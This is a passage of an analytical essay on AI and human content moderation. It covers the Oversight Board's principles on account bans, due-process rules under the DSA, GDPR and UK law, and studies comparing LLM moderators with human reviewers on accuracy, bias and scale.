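The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission, mostly from people who had lost accounts and did not understand why or thought the reason was wrong. Many wrote that Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. Others had lost accounts that strangers had broken into.

Many of them complained that they couldn't appeal, or that Meta seemed to have decided their appeal automatically, sometimes rejecting it within moments. Some opened a new account to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support agents, and still got no useful help. Some then lost the new account too, because Meta prohibits banned users from opening another.

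These comments come from people who chose to write, so we cannot use them to estimate how many bans are wrong. Some commenters may have broken the rules and not want to admit it, and the Oversight Board calls many of the accounts of failed appeals anecdotal. The complaints about speed are harder to dismiss, because if Meta really refuses an appeal within moments, it is unlikely that a person has read the user's explanation and looked at the account. Meta could settle the question by publishing how long appeals take and how many a person decides.

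Not every disputed ban begins with a model. In the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), one user describes losing an Instagram account of more than 15 years, and a Threads account, after copyright complaints. Another commenter asks Meta to record what triggered each ban, including any model or rule, and whether a person reviewed it. Without such records, neither the user nor the Board can tell whether a model, the complainant or a reviewer made the mistake.

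### Principles, not formal recommendations

The Board responded to these complaints with principles for Meta and other platforms. Platforms should tell users which rule they broke, what penalty they received, and what part automation played in the review and in the penalty. Users should still have access to this information and to the appeal after losing their account. A dashboard should list their past violations and the status of any appeal.

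An appeal should also let the user explain in writing why the decision is wrong. The Board does not consider an appeal effective if the same automated process receives the same inputs again. Suppose a model disables the account of a shop owner who wrote "someone should burn this place down" under a photograph of her own shop. The model will probably repeat its mistake if the appeal sends back only the post, but it may change its answer if it also receives her explanation that the pipes have burst again. Somebody making a real threat could write the same explanation, though, so a person or a better-informed system has to check who owns the shop.

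The Board wants platforms to use advances in AI in appeals while prioritising human review in "edge cases", especially for bans after a single violation. It does not define an edge case, so a platform could count only low-confidence decisions. A user whom a model wrongly flags for child exploitation with high confidence would then not reach a person. The Board's remark about single-violation bans suggests that it would want a person to review that appeal, but its wording does not require this.

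The Board wants platforms to publish the number of accounts disabled under each kind of rule and the number disabled after a government request, by region and language. Surprisingly, its list omits the number disabled without human review and the number restored on appeal. Under the principles, individual users would therefore learn more about automation in their own cases than the public would learn about automation overall.

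All of this is guidance, because the Board treated the case as a pilot and made no formal recommendations in its June decision. Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*), and it reports on its progress with them. The Board also upheld the ban and the removals, so Meta did not have to reverse anything.

Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* found it unclear whether Meta planned any substantial change. Before the Board ruled, Turner wrote that its review would make decisions about accounts more transparent, which at least gives users something to hold the company to.

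The Board may go further in its next account case, announced on 2 December. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) concerns an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders. Two users reported the account, and a human reviewer found that the picture broke Meta's rules. Meta permanently disabled the account, which had posted nothing else. The user never appealed, but Meta referred the case to the Board. A human reviewer's decision can evidently raise the same questions about proportion and context as a model's.

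### What the Digital Services Act requires

Some of these protections are already law in the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions, hear complaints about them and report on their moderation.

Under Article 17, a platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must identify the rule and the facts behind the decision, explain how to contest it, and disclose any use of automated means to find the content or decide what to do about it. The platform must send the statement by the date the restriction begins, so it doesn't have to hear the user's side first.

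An LLM can easily write such a statement, but Article 17 requires the facts the platform actually relied on, and a model's explanation may not reflect them. The article also doesn't specify how much a platform must disclose about the automation. "We used automated technology" might be enough, although it wouldn't tell the user whether a classifier or an LLM made the decision, or whether a person approved it.

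Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Under Article 20(6), suitably qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not leave them to automated tools alone. Nothing in Articles 14 to 20 requires a person to approve the first decision, and the duty to disclose automated decisions would make little sense if the Act prohibited them. The DSA therefore appears to let a model make the first decision alone, but it rules out the fifth degree of autonomy, in which the model decides the complaint alone.

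The Act does not define "supervision". A platform would clearly comply if a qualified employee read and decided each complaint. If the employee instead watched a dashboard and checked one complaint in a hundred, the model would decide the other 99 by itself, which seems incompatible with the ban on solely automated decisions. It is harder to judge an arrangement in which the employee approves the model's recommendations at a rate of one every ten seconds, because a person takes part in every decision but may add nothing to it. A court or regulator would have to say how much attention the law requires.

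Articles 17 and 20 also have gaps. A platform owes no statement of reasons for deceptive high-volume commercial content, so a genuine seller whom software mistakes for a spammer may not get one. Both articles cover restrictions a platform imposes because of information the user provided, but platforms also restrict accounts for their behaviour. After Meta wrongly restricted the No Kings protest coalition's account in October, its spokesman Andy Stone traced the error to a spike in the account's "reading" behaviour, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026). Taken literally, the articles might give a European user who lost an account for suspicious reading no right to reasons or a complaint.

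Users who lose a complaint can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21, usually for free or a small fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision does not bind the platform. Both sides must engage in good faith, but Meta did not send Appeals Centre Europe the relevant content in most account-ban cases, which suggests that the process relies heavily on the platform's cooperation.

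### Data protection and the British rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, may limit fully automated first decisions where the DSA does not. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person state their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

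Permanently losing an account that someone relies on to earn a living could well be significant enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, though having one joke removed probably would not. A platform might reply that it needs automated bans to perform its contract with users, or that the DSA authorises them, but the DSA's duty to disclose automated decisions does not obviously permit platforms to make them.

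A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when a person approves it. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, Article 22 may still apply to a platform whose reviewers nearly always accept a model's score, though the case was about credit, not moderation.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would make it easier for platforms to rely on the contract exception. It would allow an automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The right to human intervention would remain. The amendment needs the agreement of the Parliament and the Council.

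Britain has already moved further in this direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally permit significant automated decisions as long as the company informs people and lets them object and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as political opinions or religious beliefs. Posts often reveal both, so a platform that bans someone over a political post may not be able to rely on the general permission. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement." This wording rules out approval without real review more clearly than "supervision" does, but it sets no minimum time or effort.

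Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, platforms must also run a complaints procedure that is easy to use and leads to appropriate action. People can complain about removed posts and bans, and in some circumstances about the use of automated detection. The Act itself does not require a human to decide these complaints.

| Law | Can a model make the first decision alone? | Does a person have to take part later? | Main open question |
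|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Apparently yes | Yes, if the user complains to the platform | What supervision by staff requires |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Only under an exception, if the effect is significant | Yes, on request, under the contract and consent exceptions | Which removals and bans are significant |
| UK data protection law | Generally yes, with stricter limits for sensitive data | Yes, on request, if the decision is significant | What makes human involvement meaningful |
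| UK Online Safety Act | Yes | The Act does not require it | What counts as appropriate action on a complaint |

### What platforms have to report

The DSA also requires platforms to publish figures that could help the public judge these systems. Under Article 15, platforms must report at least once a year how many complaints they received, how long they took to decide them, and how often they reversed a decision. They must also describe their automated tools and give indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. According to the European Commission, the largest platforms must report every six months and include their moderators' qualifications and language skills. Article 42 (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) requires them to break down both their moderation staff and their accuracy indicators by official EU language.

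Meta has offered less for its LLMs, publishing only averages. A breakdown by language can reveal problems that an overall figure hides, such as TikTok's lack of Maltese and Irish experts in 2024. But the law lets platforms largely choose how to measure accuracy. One platform might compare its automated decisions with those of its best reviewers, while another might count every decision as correct unless someone successfully appealed it. The second method would produce a higher figure if users found it difficult to appeal. A platform can also report the precision of its removals without estimating how many violations it missed.

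TikTok's filing for the first half of 2026 implies that the company removed roughly 98 million uploads in the EU without human review. TikTok gave an accuracy rate of 97.6 per cent for such decisions in the previous half-year. At that rate, about 2.3 million of the removals were mistakes, even by TikTok's own standard. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two periods and assumes that the rate, which also covers other actions, holds for removals.

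The same filing allows a rough estimate of how much moderator time human appeals would take. If 5 per cent of the users behind those 98 million removals complained, TikTok's 3,738 EU moderators would each have about ten complaints per working day, or 50 minutes of work at five minutes each. If 30 per cent complained, each moderator would have about 63 a day and would spend more than five hours on them. Having a human decide every complaint therefore seems practical when few users complain, but it could take up most of the workforce's time when many do. A platform that makes appealing easier also increases the work it must do to meet its duty under Article 20(6).

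Large platforms must also submit their statements of reasons to the Commission's DSA Transparency Database, which opened in September 2023 and is open to anyone to search. Each record shows separately whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. This distinction is useful because a platform may use software to find almost everything but have people decide most of it.

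The records are much less useful for comparing platforms, because companies fill them in themselves and could describe the same process differently. If a model recommends a removal and a reviewer approves it in five seconds, one company might call the decision partly automated and another might call it human. The records also have no category for LLMs, so they might not show that a platform had replaced an old classifier with an LLM.

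Adding up the records would not give a reliable figure for the EU either. Online marketplaces file alongside social networks, and one marketplace that automatically delists millions of products can file more records than several platforms that moderate speech. The database also omits the posts and the results of appeals, so outsiders can learn that a model made a decision but not whether it was right. Platforms need not report spam that falls under the exception in Article 17, and the database does not include violations that they left up.

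### Victims of missed violations

This last omission reflects a limit of due process as a whole. In the earlier example with 10,000 posts, the platform wrongly removed 30 and missed 50 violations. It can notify everyone who wrote one of the 30 removed posts and offer them an appeal. Unless somebody reports the 50 missed posts, there is no decision to explain or contest. The people hurt by those posts may not know they exist.

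EU law does give some rights to people who report content. Under Article 16, anyone can notify a platform of content they consider illegal. The platform must tell them what it decided and whether it used automation, and under Article 20 they can complain if it leaves the content up. The journalist could have used these rights against the bullseyes if she had been in the EU. It is less certain that they would have helped with the sexual slur, which broke Meta's rules but may have been legal. Someone reporting a death threat also needs a quick decision, which a right to complain afterwards doesn't provide.

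Due process may make missed violations more common. If a platform must pay for a notice, a statement of reasons and possibly a human appeal each time it removes a post, but pays nothing for most violations it overlooks, it has an incentive to enforce less. Automation lowers the cost of notices and statements of reasons, which is one point in favour of models. Giving rights to people who report content also weakens that incentive, because inaction then has a cost too.

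SMEX, a digital rights group, stresses that the Board looked beyond the facts of the June case to transparency, due process and appeals. The Board's emphasis is understandable because so many banned users sent comments, but probably few targets of threats responded to a consultation about disabled accounts. The Board did address these targets, proposing a dedicated reporting channel for high-risk people and a programme for platforms to share information about credible threats.

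An appeal can also come too late to help the person punished. The error that hit No Kings came on a weekend of nationwide protests, and the organisers could not recover the lost time when their accounts were restored. In an October statement, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) asked why the accounts weren't in cross-check, a Meta programme that ensures human review before a damaging decision about important civic groups. They also thought Meta should have escalated the action against President Lula's advertising accounts to expert reviewers.

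The co-chairs asked for a person to take part in the first decision, which due process alone does not require. Their reasoning fits the cost rule, because the harm from a wrongful restriction during a protest or an election is large and hard to reverse. But cross-check protects accounts that Meta has already recognised as important, much as the journalist's contacts protected her. A small shop owner who receives a threat on a Friday night has neither cross-check nor contacts, and her safety depends on whether a model or a reviewer reads her report in time.

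## Do models make fewer mistakes than reviewers?

A model would probably read the shop owner's report sooner than a reviewer, but that helps her only if the model recognises the threat. People who want models to enforce first assume that models are now at least as accurate as reviewers, and many who want people in the decision doubt it. The published tests don't settle this, because most of them don't compare models with reviewers who judged the same posts.

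### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair test, the model and the reviewers would judge the same posts with the same information, and someone independent of both would supply the reference labels. The testers would also report results separately for each language and each kind of rule. Otherwise, a good average could hide poor results on threats, as in the earlier example where most of the cases were spam.

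Testers most easily overlook the need for a test set with a realistic share of violations. Suppose that 2.7 per cent of a million posts break a rule, and that a model correctly judges 95 per cent of both the violating and the harmless posts. It flags 25,650 of the 27,000 violations, but also 48,650 of the 973,000 harmless posts, so only about 35 per cent of the flagged posts are violations. To raise that share to 90 per cent while finding as many violations, the model would have to judge about 99.7 per cent of the harmless posts correctly.

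A reviewer with the same accuracy would have much higher precision, because she mostly sees posts that users have reported or software has flagged. If half the posts in her queue break a rule, 95 per cent of her removals are correct. Judged by precision alone, she would seem far better than the model, although the two are equally accurate. A company can also overestimate a model this way if it finds a precision of 95 per cent on a test set in which half the posts are violations, then lets the model act on every post users upload.

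### A test on Bluesky posts

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 4,000 public Bluesky posts, a realistic share of which were violations. The test set, ModerationBench, has four groups of 1,000 posts.

| Group | How the researchers chose the posts | Judged unsafe by people |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from everything users posted | 2.7% |
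| Moderated | Posts Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts by verified organisations such as news outlets and universities | 0% |

"Unsafe" means that a post deserved a label under Bluesky's rules, and Bluesky permits much of this material once it has one. Two of the researchers labelled every post separately, and a third settled their disagreements. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. (Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.)

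The researchers compared systems on the random posts by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 and Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. They conclude from this that models can substantially outperform the deployed system.

The models look worse when judged by their number of mistakes. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall. Those figures fit a total of 24 unsafe posts, so three of the original 27 seem not to have been scored.

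| System | Unsafe posts found | Unsafe posts missed | Safe posts flagged | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 16 | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 15 | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 | 14 | 10 | 31 | 41 |
| Bluesky's system | 3 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The best model made as many mistakes as Bluesky's system, and the other three made more. The models missed far fewer violations but flagged some harmless posts, while Bluesky's system flagged none in this sample. Which is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If a missed violation counts five times as much as a wrongful flag, as in Yadav's calculation, all four models beat Bluesky's system, with weighted totals of 53 to 81 against 105. If a wrongful flag counts five times as much as a missed violation, Bluesky's total is 21 and Gemini's is 73. A platform could therefore reasonably let Gemini put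 warning labels on photographs but not ban users.

All of these figures are imprecise because there were only 24 unsafe posts. Gemini's precision of 55 per cent is based on 29 flagged posts, and its true value could easily be anywhere from about 38 to 72 per cent.

The test also measures Bluesky's whole moderation system, not just its reviewers. Software applies six of the nine labels, and moderators apply the ones for rudeness, intolerance and threats. A moderator may never have seen a rude post that nobody reported, but the test still counts it as missed. The result is good evidence that models can read posts nobody reads now, but not that a model understands a post better than a moderator who is looking at it.

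The other groups are even less suitable for comparing the two. Bluesky's system scores zero on the near-moderated posts because the researchers picked posts it had left alone, and it has perfect recall on the moderated posts because they picked posts it had labelled. The groups are more useful for comparing one model's results across them. Gemini's precision was 88 per cent on the moderated posts, 80 per cent on the near-moderated ones and 55 per cent on the random ones. Harder posts may explain some of the drop, but most of it is to be expected as violations become rarer.

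None of the four models flagged any posts by verified organisations when given Bluesky's full rules, but each wrongly flagged between 13 and 31 of the roughly 960 harmless posts in the random group. A company that tested for wrongful removals only on posts by newspapers and universities might conclude that there were none.

### Rules or examples

Majumdar and colleagues also compared two ways of explaining a platform's policy to a model. The first was to give it written rules, either Bluesky's short definitions of the labels (242 words) or the full policy of about 3,000 words, with its reasons and detailed exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish its instructions to moderators, so the researchers took the details from the rules of Hive, the company that labels Bluesky's images. The second was to give the model ten posts that Bluesky had moderated for each label, along with ten safe posts.

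Models given only the short definitions flagged many more posts than people did. Giving them the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 scores by up to 25 per cent. So a platform that tests a model with a one-line summary of its policy will probably underestimate the model.

With Gemini, the best set of examples worked about as well as the rules, with an F1 score of 0.59. GPT-5.6 found 21 of the 24 unsafe posts with examples and 14 with rules, but it wrongly flagged 56 posts with examples and 31 with rules. Typical examples of each violation helped more than the examples most similar to the post under review. The similar ones made models apply labels such as "rude" too freely. Examples were also slower, because the model had to process dozens of extra images with each post. Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute with the full rules and about 10 with examples. Rules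 also suit platforms that want to change policy quickly, since editing a paragraph is easier than assembling a new set of examples.

Specialised safety models did worse than general ones. Meta's Llama Guard 4, which checks what users ask chatbots and what chatbots answer, had an F1 score of 0.24 when applying Bluesky's rules to random posts, while the general model it came from scored 0.44. Shieldstral, a model trained to follow whatever policy it receives, found 23 of the 24 unsafe posts but flagged more than a third of all the random posts. These results are some reason for caution about the specialised models described earlier, such as CoPE, although the test did not include CoPE.

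### Reviewers and models on the same videos

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared models directly with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. About a third of the videos were in English, and they were apparently the same ones on which Bachar and colleagues later tested escalation. The reviewers watched up to the first minute of each video. The models received the same minute, as video or as still frames with a transcript, and answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the video featured alcohol.

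| | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Cost for all videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

The reviewers were clearly more accurate, but the cheapest models cost less than a thirtieth as much. On these figures, the reviewers made about 40 mistakes and Gemini 2.0 Flash made about 170. Almost all of Gemini's mistakes were harmless videos that it flagged, and it missed slightly fewer risky videos than the reviewers did.

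The gap would probably be wider on a real platform, where far fewer videos are risky than the roughly 55 per cent in this collection. If the same error rates held where only 2.7 per cent of videos were risky, about 53 per cent of the reviewers' flags would be correct, compared with about 11 per cent of Gemini's. This estimate is pessimistic, because harmless videos chosen at random are likely to be easier to recognise than those in the collection. Even so, an F1 score of 0.91 on a balanced test set is a poor guide to how well a system would work if it had to scan everything.

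However, there are good reasons to doubt the reviewers' near-perfect score. It comes from a senior colleague's check of a sample of their labels, and that colleague, who probably had the same training, may have made some of the same errors. Unchecked labels presumably became the reference for scoring the models, so a model that correctly disagreed with a careless reviewer would have lost a point. In one case, the senior colleague caught a reviewer's failure to recognise a fictional serial killer as violent content, which every model had labelled correctly.

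The task also differed from enforcement. Advertisers use such labels to keep their ads away from videos they dislike, including innocent ones made for children. A wrong label costs the video's maker some advertising money but doesn't remove the video. All four authors work at Zefr, the moderation vendor that employs most of Bachar's co-authors. They recommend combining models with people, which is a sensible reading of their results but may also suit the company's business.

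Models have improved since early 2025, so the reviewers' lead may have shrunk or disappeared, but the mistakes Levi and colleagues recorded still show where models can go wrong. Every model mistook a Japanese video about caffeine addiction for one about drugs, and two made the same mistake with a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer". The study found the models generally weaker outside English but gave no scores by language, so a platform could not use it to decide whether to trust a model with, say, Arabic or Portuguese.

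### Meta's percentages

Meta has made the boldest claims about accuracy. In 2025 it wrote that LLMs were beginning to operate "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", according to an NPR story carried by the radio station WBHM. In June 2026, heise online relayed stronger results from the Financial Times, in which the models made 13 per cent fewer errors than people on average and found 10 per cent more violations.

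Meta has not published its reviewers' error rate, the baseline for the 13 per cent reduction. If reviewers get 10 per cent of cases wrong, the model gets 8.7 per cent wrong. If reviewers get 30 per cent wrong, the model gets about 26 per cent wrong, which would hardly justify letting it act alone. Meta's 10 per cent figure puts an upper limit on the share of violations its reviewers found. If the model found 10 per cent more violations than the reviewers did, they found at most 91 per cent, because the model cannot have found more than 100 per cent. The reviewers in Levi's study found 97 per cent, so either Meta's cases were harder or its reviewers were less thorough.

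Even if both claims are true, wrongful removals could have risen. Suppose a test contains 1,000 posts, 500 of which break a rule.

| | Reviewers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 400 | 440 |
| Violations missed | 100 | 60 |
| Harmless posts removed | 50 | 70 |
| All errors | 150 | 130 |

This hypothetical model finds 10 per cent more violations and makes 13 per cent fewer errors, but it removes 40 per cent more harmless posts. If Meta counts only wrongful removals as errors, its results must be better than this. Meta could settle the question by publishing separate figures for wrongful removals and missed violations.

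According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Facebook and Instagram wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of posts and other items that users produced in those three months. This is a share of all content, most of which nobody would think of removing, so it does not measure how often removals are mistaken. If users produced 200 billion items, up to 200 million could have been wrongly removed, although the actual number may be much lower. The share would also halve if Meta removed half as many items, even if the same proportion of removals were mistaken.

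Precision is more informative, and Meta deserves credit for publishing it in the same report. It was above 90 per cent on Facebook and above 87 per cent on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. By the end of June 2026, precision was around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). If the two Instagram figures are comparable, the share of wrong removals there fell from as much as 13 per cent to about 8.

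These figures cannot show whether the LLMs caused the improvement. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), which explains how the company estimates wrongful removals, counts errors by software and reviewers together. It also reports that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Overall precision therefore mostly measures how well Meta recognises spam and other common violations. If Meta removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92 per cent precision and 8 million threats with 60 per cent precision, its overall precision would still be 91 per cent.

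Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta called "a very brief period".

### Who decides what was a mistake

Meta estimates precision by having people label samples of the content it acted on (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). Two people may label the same item, with a third to break a tie. This catches careless mistakes but does little about mistakes that all the labelers learned in the same training.

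The problem gets worse when a model has learned from reviewers' past decisions, as Meta's models have, according to The Decoder. Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 posts and get 100 wrong. Of those errors, 60 come from a slang term that all the reviewers misread, and the other 40 are random slips. A model trained on many such decisions will probably learn the misreading, because it is consistent, but not the slips, because they follow no pattern. It would then judge 940 posts correctly but score 960 against the reviewers' labels, because the 60 misreadings count as correct and the 40 avoided slips count as errors. A perfect model would score only 900, so a company choosing between the two on this test would pick the one that misreads the slang.

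Experienced reviewers, such as those Meta compares its systems with, are a much better standard than ordinary reviewers because they probably make fewer random mistakes. But they may have learned the same unwritten habits as ordinary reviewers, or even trained them. Outsiders cannot judge how independent the experienced reviewers are without knowing who they are, what they saw, and whether they labelled the posts before seeing the model's answer.

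Prevalence has a similar problem. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would also use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. In the next report, Meta credited LLMs with reducing nudity on Facebook from between 0.10 and 0.11 per cent of views to between 0.07 and 0.08 per cent, but didn't specify in the overview whether AI did any of the measuring. A moderation model that failed to recognise some kind of nudity would leave those posts up, and a similar model used to measure prevalence would probably overlook them too. If the measuring model missed 30 per cent of the violations that people previously counted, it would produce the same fall without any change in what users saw.

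There is no evidence that this happened, and the models may have removed more nudity. But in the previous report, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from between 0.06 and 0.07 per cent to between 0.09 and 0.11 per cent, and Meta again attributed the rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. That rise was about as large as the fall on Facebook that Meta now credits to its models. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) describes an earlier case, in which better training raised the measured prevalence of graphic violence.

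To rule out such an effect, Meta could have people label part of the same sample without seeing the AI's answers and publish both results. An audit of its procedures would not be enough. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), which covers the last quarter of 2021, concerns how the company prepares and calculates its metrics, but a company can follow its procedures and still mislabel posts.

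Some posts have no clearly correct label. Majumdar and colleagues took the moderated posts on which Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed and had two of the researchers judge separately which model had decided better. The researchers' agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.27. Where one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, they preferred the same decision only 40 per cent of the time. Some disagreement was to be expected because these were the hardest posts, but the same team had agreed closely on the benchmark as a whole. If careful people who have studied the policy can't agree on which decision was the mistake, a claim that a model makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes on such posts means little.

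### What is known for each kind of content

The best evidence in the models' favour is that recent ones find many rule-breaking posts that a platform's existing mix of software and moderators leaves unlabelled. This probably applies most to sexual and graphic material, which five of Bluesky's nine labels cover. The models also flag harmless posts that Bluesky's system leaves alone, so it would be wrong to call them more accurate unless missing a violation is much worse than flagging a harmless post.

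Professional reviewers made fewer mistakes than models in 2025 on videos about subjects such as drugs and war, but those models are now old, and the size of the gap depends on the company's own checking. Meta claims large and plausible gains on scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, but it benefits if people believe those claims. Neither reviewers nor models are clearly more accurate on insults, threats and hate speech, partly because people disagree about the right answers. There is even less evidence for languages other than English. The Oversight Board's co-chairs were right that Meta's shift requires more data gathering and assessment.

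Meta could settle much of this by giving 20,000 review requests it already has to both its models and its ordinary reviewers, without showing either the other's decisions. If they disagreed on 2,000, an independent panel would have to judge only those, because where the two sides agree, they are either both right or both wrong. If the panel sided with the models 1,100 times and with the reviewers 900 times, the models would have made 200 fewer mistakes, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. The panel must not know which side made which decision, and it should have more time and context than either had.

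To find out how many mistakes both sides share, the panel would also have to label a sample of the other 18,000 cases. It would need more disagreements in each language too. A result of 110 to 90 in Portuguese could easily be luck, so Meta would need perhaps ten times as many Portuguese cases to tell which side was better. When the panel is evenly divided, it should record the split and award the case to neither side. Many such splits under one rule would suggest that the policy team needs to rewrite it.

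## Can people catch a model's mistakes at scale?

If Meta ran this test and its models did slightly better than its reviewers, the models could still do more harm, because an error rate doesn't show who suffers from the mistakes or how long they last. A thousand reviewers who each err at random on 5 per cent of cases spread their mistakes over all kinds of posts and users, while a model with the same error rate may make most of its mistakes on one kind of post.

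### Scattered and repeated mistakes

In a hypothetical set of a million harmless posts, 40,000 contain a friendly phrase from a regional dialect that outsiders mistake for a threat. Human reviewers misjudge 5 per cent of all the posts. The model misreads the phrase every time but judges the rest very accurately.

| Wrongful removals | Reviewers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with the phrase | 2,000 of 40,000 | 40,000 of 40,000 |
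| Other posts | 48,000 of 960,000 | 10,000 of 960,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Most users are better off with the model, which wrongly removes about 1 per cent of their posts, compared with 5 per cent for human reviewers. Someone who uses the phrase 20 times a year is much worse off. Reviewers would remove one of those posts on average, and if the platform restricts accounts after five strikes, her chance of a restriction is about one in 400. The model would remove every post containing the phrase, so she would reach the limit on the fifth.

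Some models misread reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group use among themselves with pride or affection. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that are sometimes used this way. At least five people from the relevant community labelled each post, and they judged about 59 per cent of the uses to be reclaimed. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though the test was not quite fair to it because its developers built it mainly to check conversations with chatbots. The other models' agreement with the community's labels was also poor, ranging from slightly below chance to a kappa of 0.30, and was worst for the slur against Black people.

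The models were mostly small and are no longer new, and the sample was only 300 posts. The annotators also had to assume that each author belonged to the group, which a platform often can't check. The study is still useful because Chance and Chang tried to correct the mistake. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt brought GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the community's judgment but made two other models worse. They also gave Google's ShieldGemma an extra sentence stating that reclaimed use breaks no rule. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so some real abuse could go undetected. Two of the moderation models didn't allow such changes. A policy team that finds this kind of mistake therefore can't assume that adding a sentence to the instructions will fix it.

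People can also exploit a mistake that a model keeps making, as attackers did in 2026 when they used Meta's AI support assistant to get into other people's accounts.

### One cartoon and 215 appeals

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon of the national police crest showing three officers beating a person lying on the ground. Meta's software removed it 16 months later. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a bank of material from criminal organisations, and the software was removing every copy it found. Meta required two reviewers to agree before adding an image to this bank, so a second opinion evidently hadn't prevented the mistake.

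Of the 215 users who appealed such removals, 210 (98 per cent) succeeded. Meta rejected the appeal of the user whose case reached the Board. It dropped its original reason for removing the cartoon but decided that the cartoon broke the rule against violence and incitement instead. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

The removals and successful appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time Meta removed this user's post. The cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Oversight Board raised the case. Meta restored the remaining posts and canceled the penalties that came with the removals only after the Board raised it.

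People had therefore caught the same mistake 210 times without stopping it, because each successful appeal corrected the decision on one post but not its cause. Far fewer appeals would have been enough to reveal the problem. If 5 per cent of appeals normally succeed, the chance that the first three about one image all succeed is one in 8,000. Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes work on flagging doubtful bank entries for another review and early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that would use appeals to find the causes of wrongful removals.

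This case involved matching software, not an LLM, and the mistake was relatively easy to trace because all the removed posts contained the same image. Meta could correct it by deleting one entry from the bank. If an LLM misreads a dialect phrase, the posts it removes may have little in common besides that phrase. To trace the mistake, somebody would have to notice that hundreds of successful appeals, decided by different reviewers, concerned the same phrase.

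Software faults can be hard to notice too. If a bug like the one Meta had in late 2025 doubles wrongful removals for two days, the quarterly total rises by only about 2 per cent. Meta found that bug, but its summary of the period leaves out how it did so, how long the bug lasted and whether the affected users got their posts back.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Whether a platform removes a post can also depend on which of several equally good models it uses. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same classifier 40 times on the same labelled texts, changing only the random seed, a number that determines some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as an existing public model and ran them on four collections of toxic and harmless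 statements. For 34 per cent of the statements, the versions did not all give the same label. The figure was 24 per cent for the 16 versions they kept of a second classifier.

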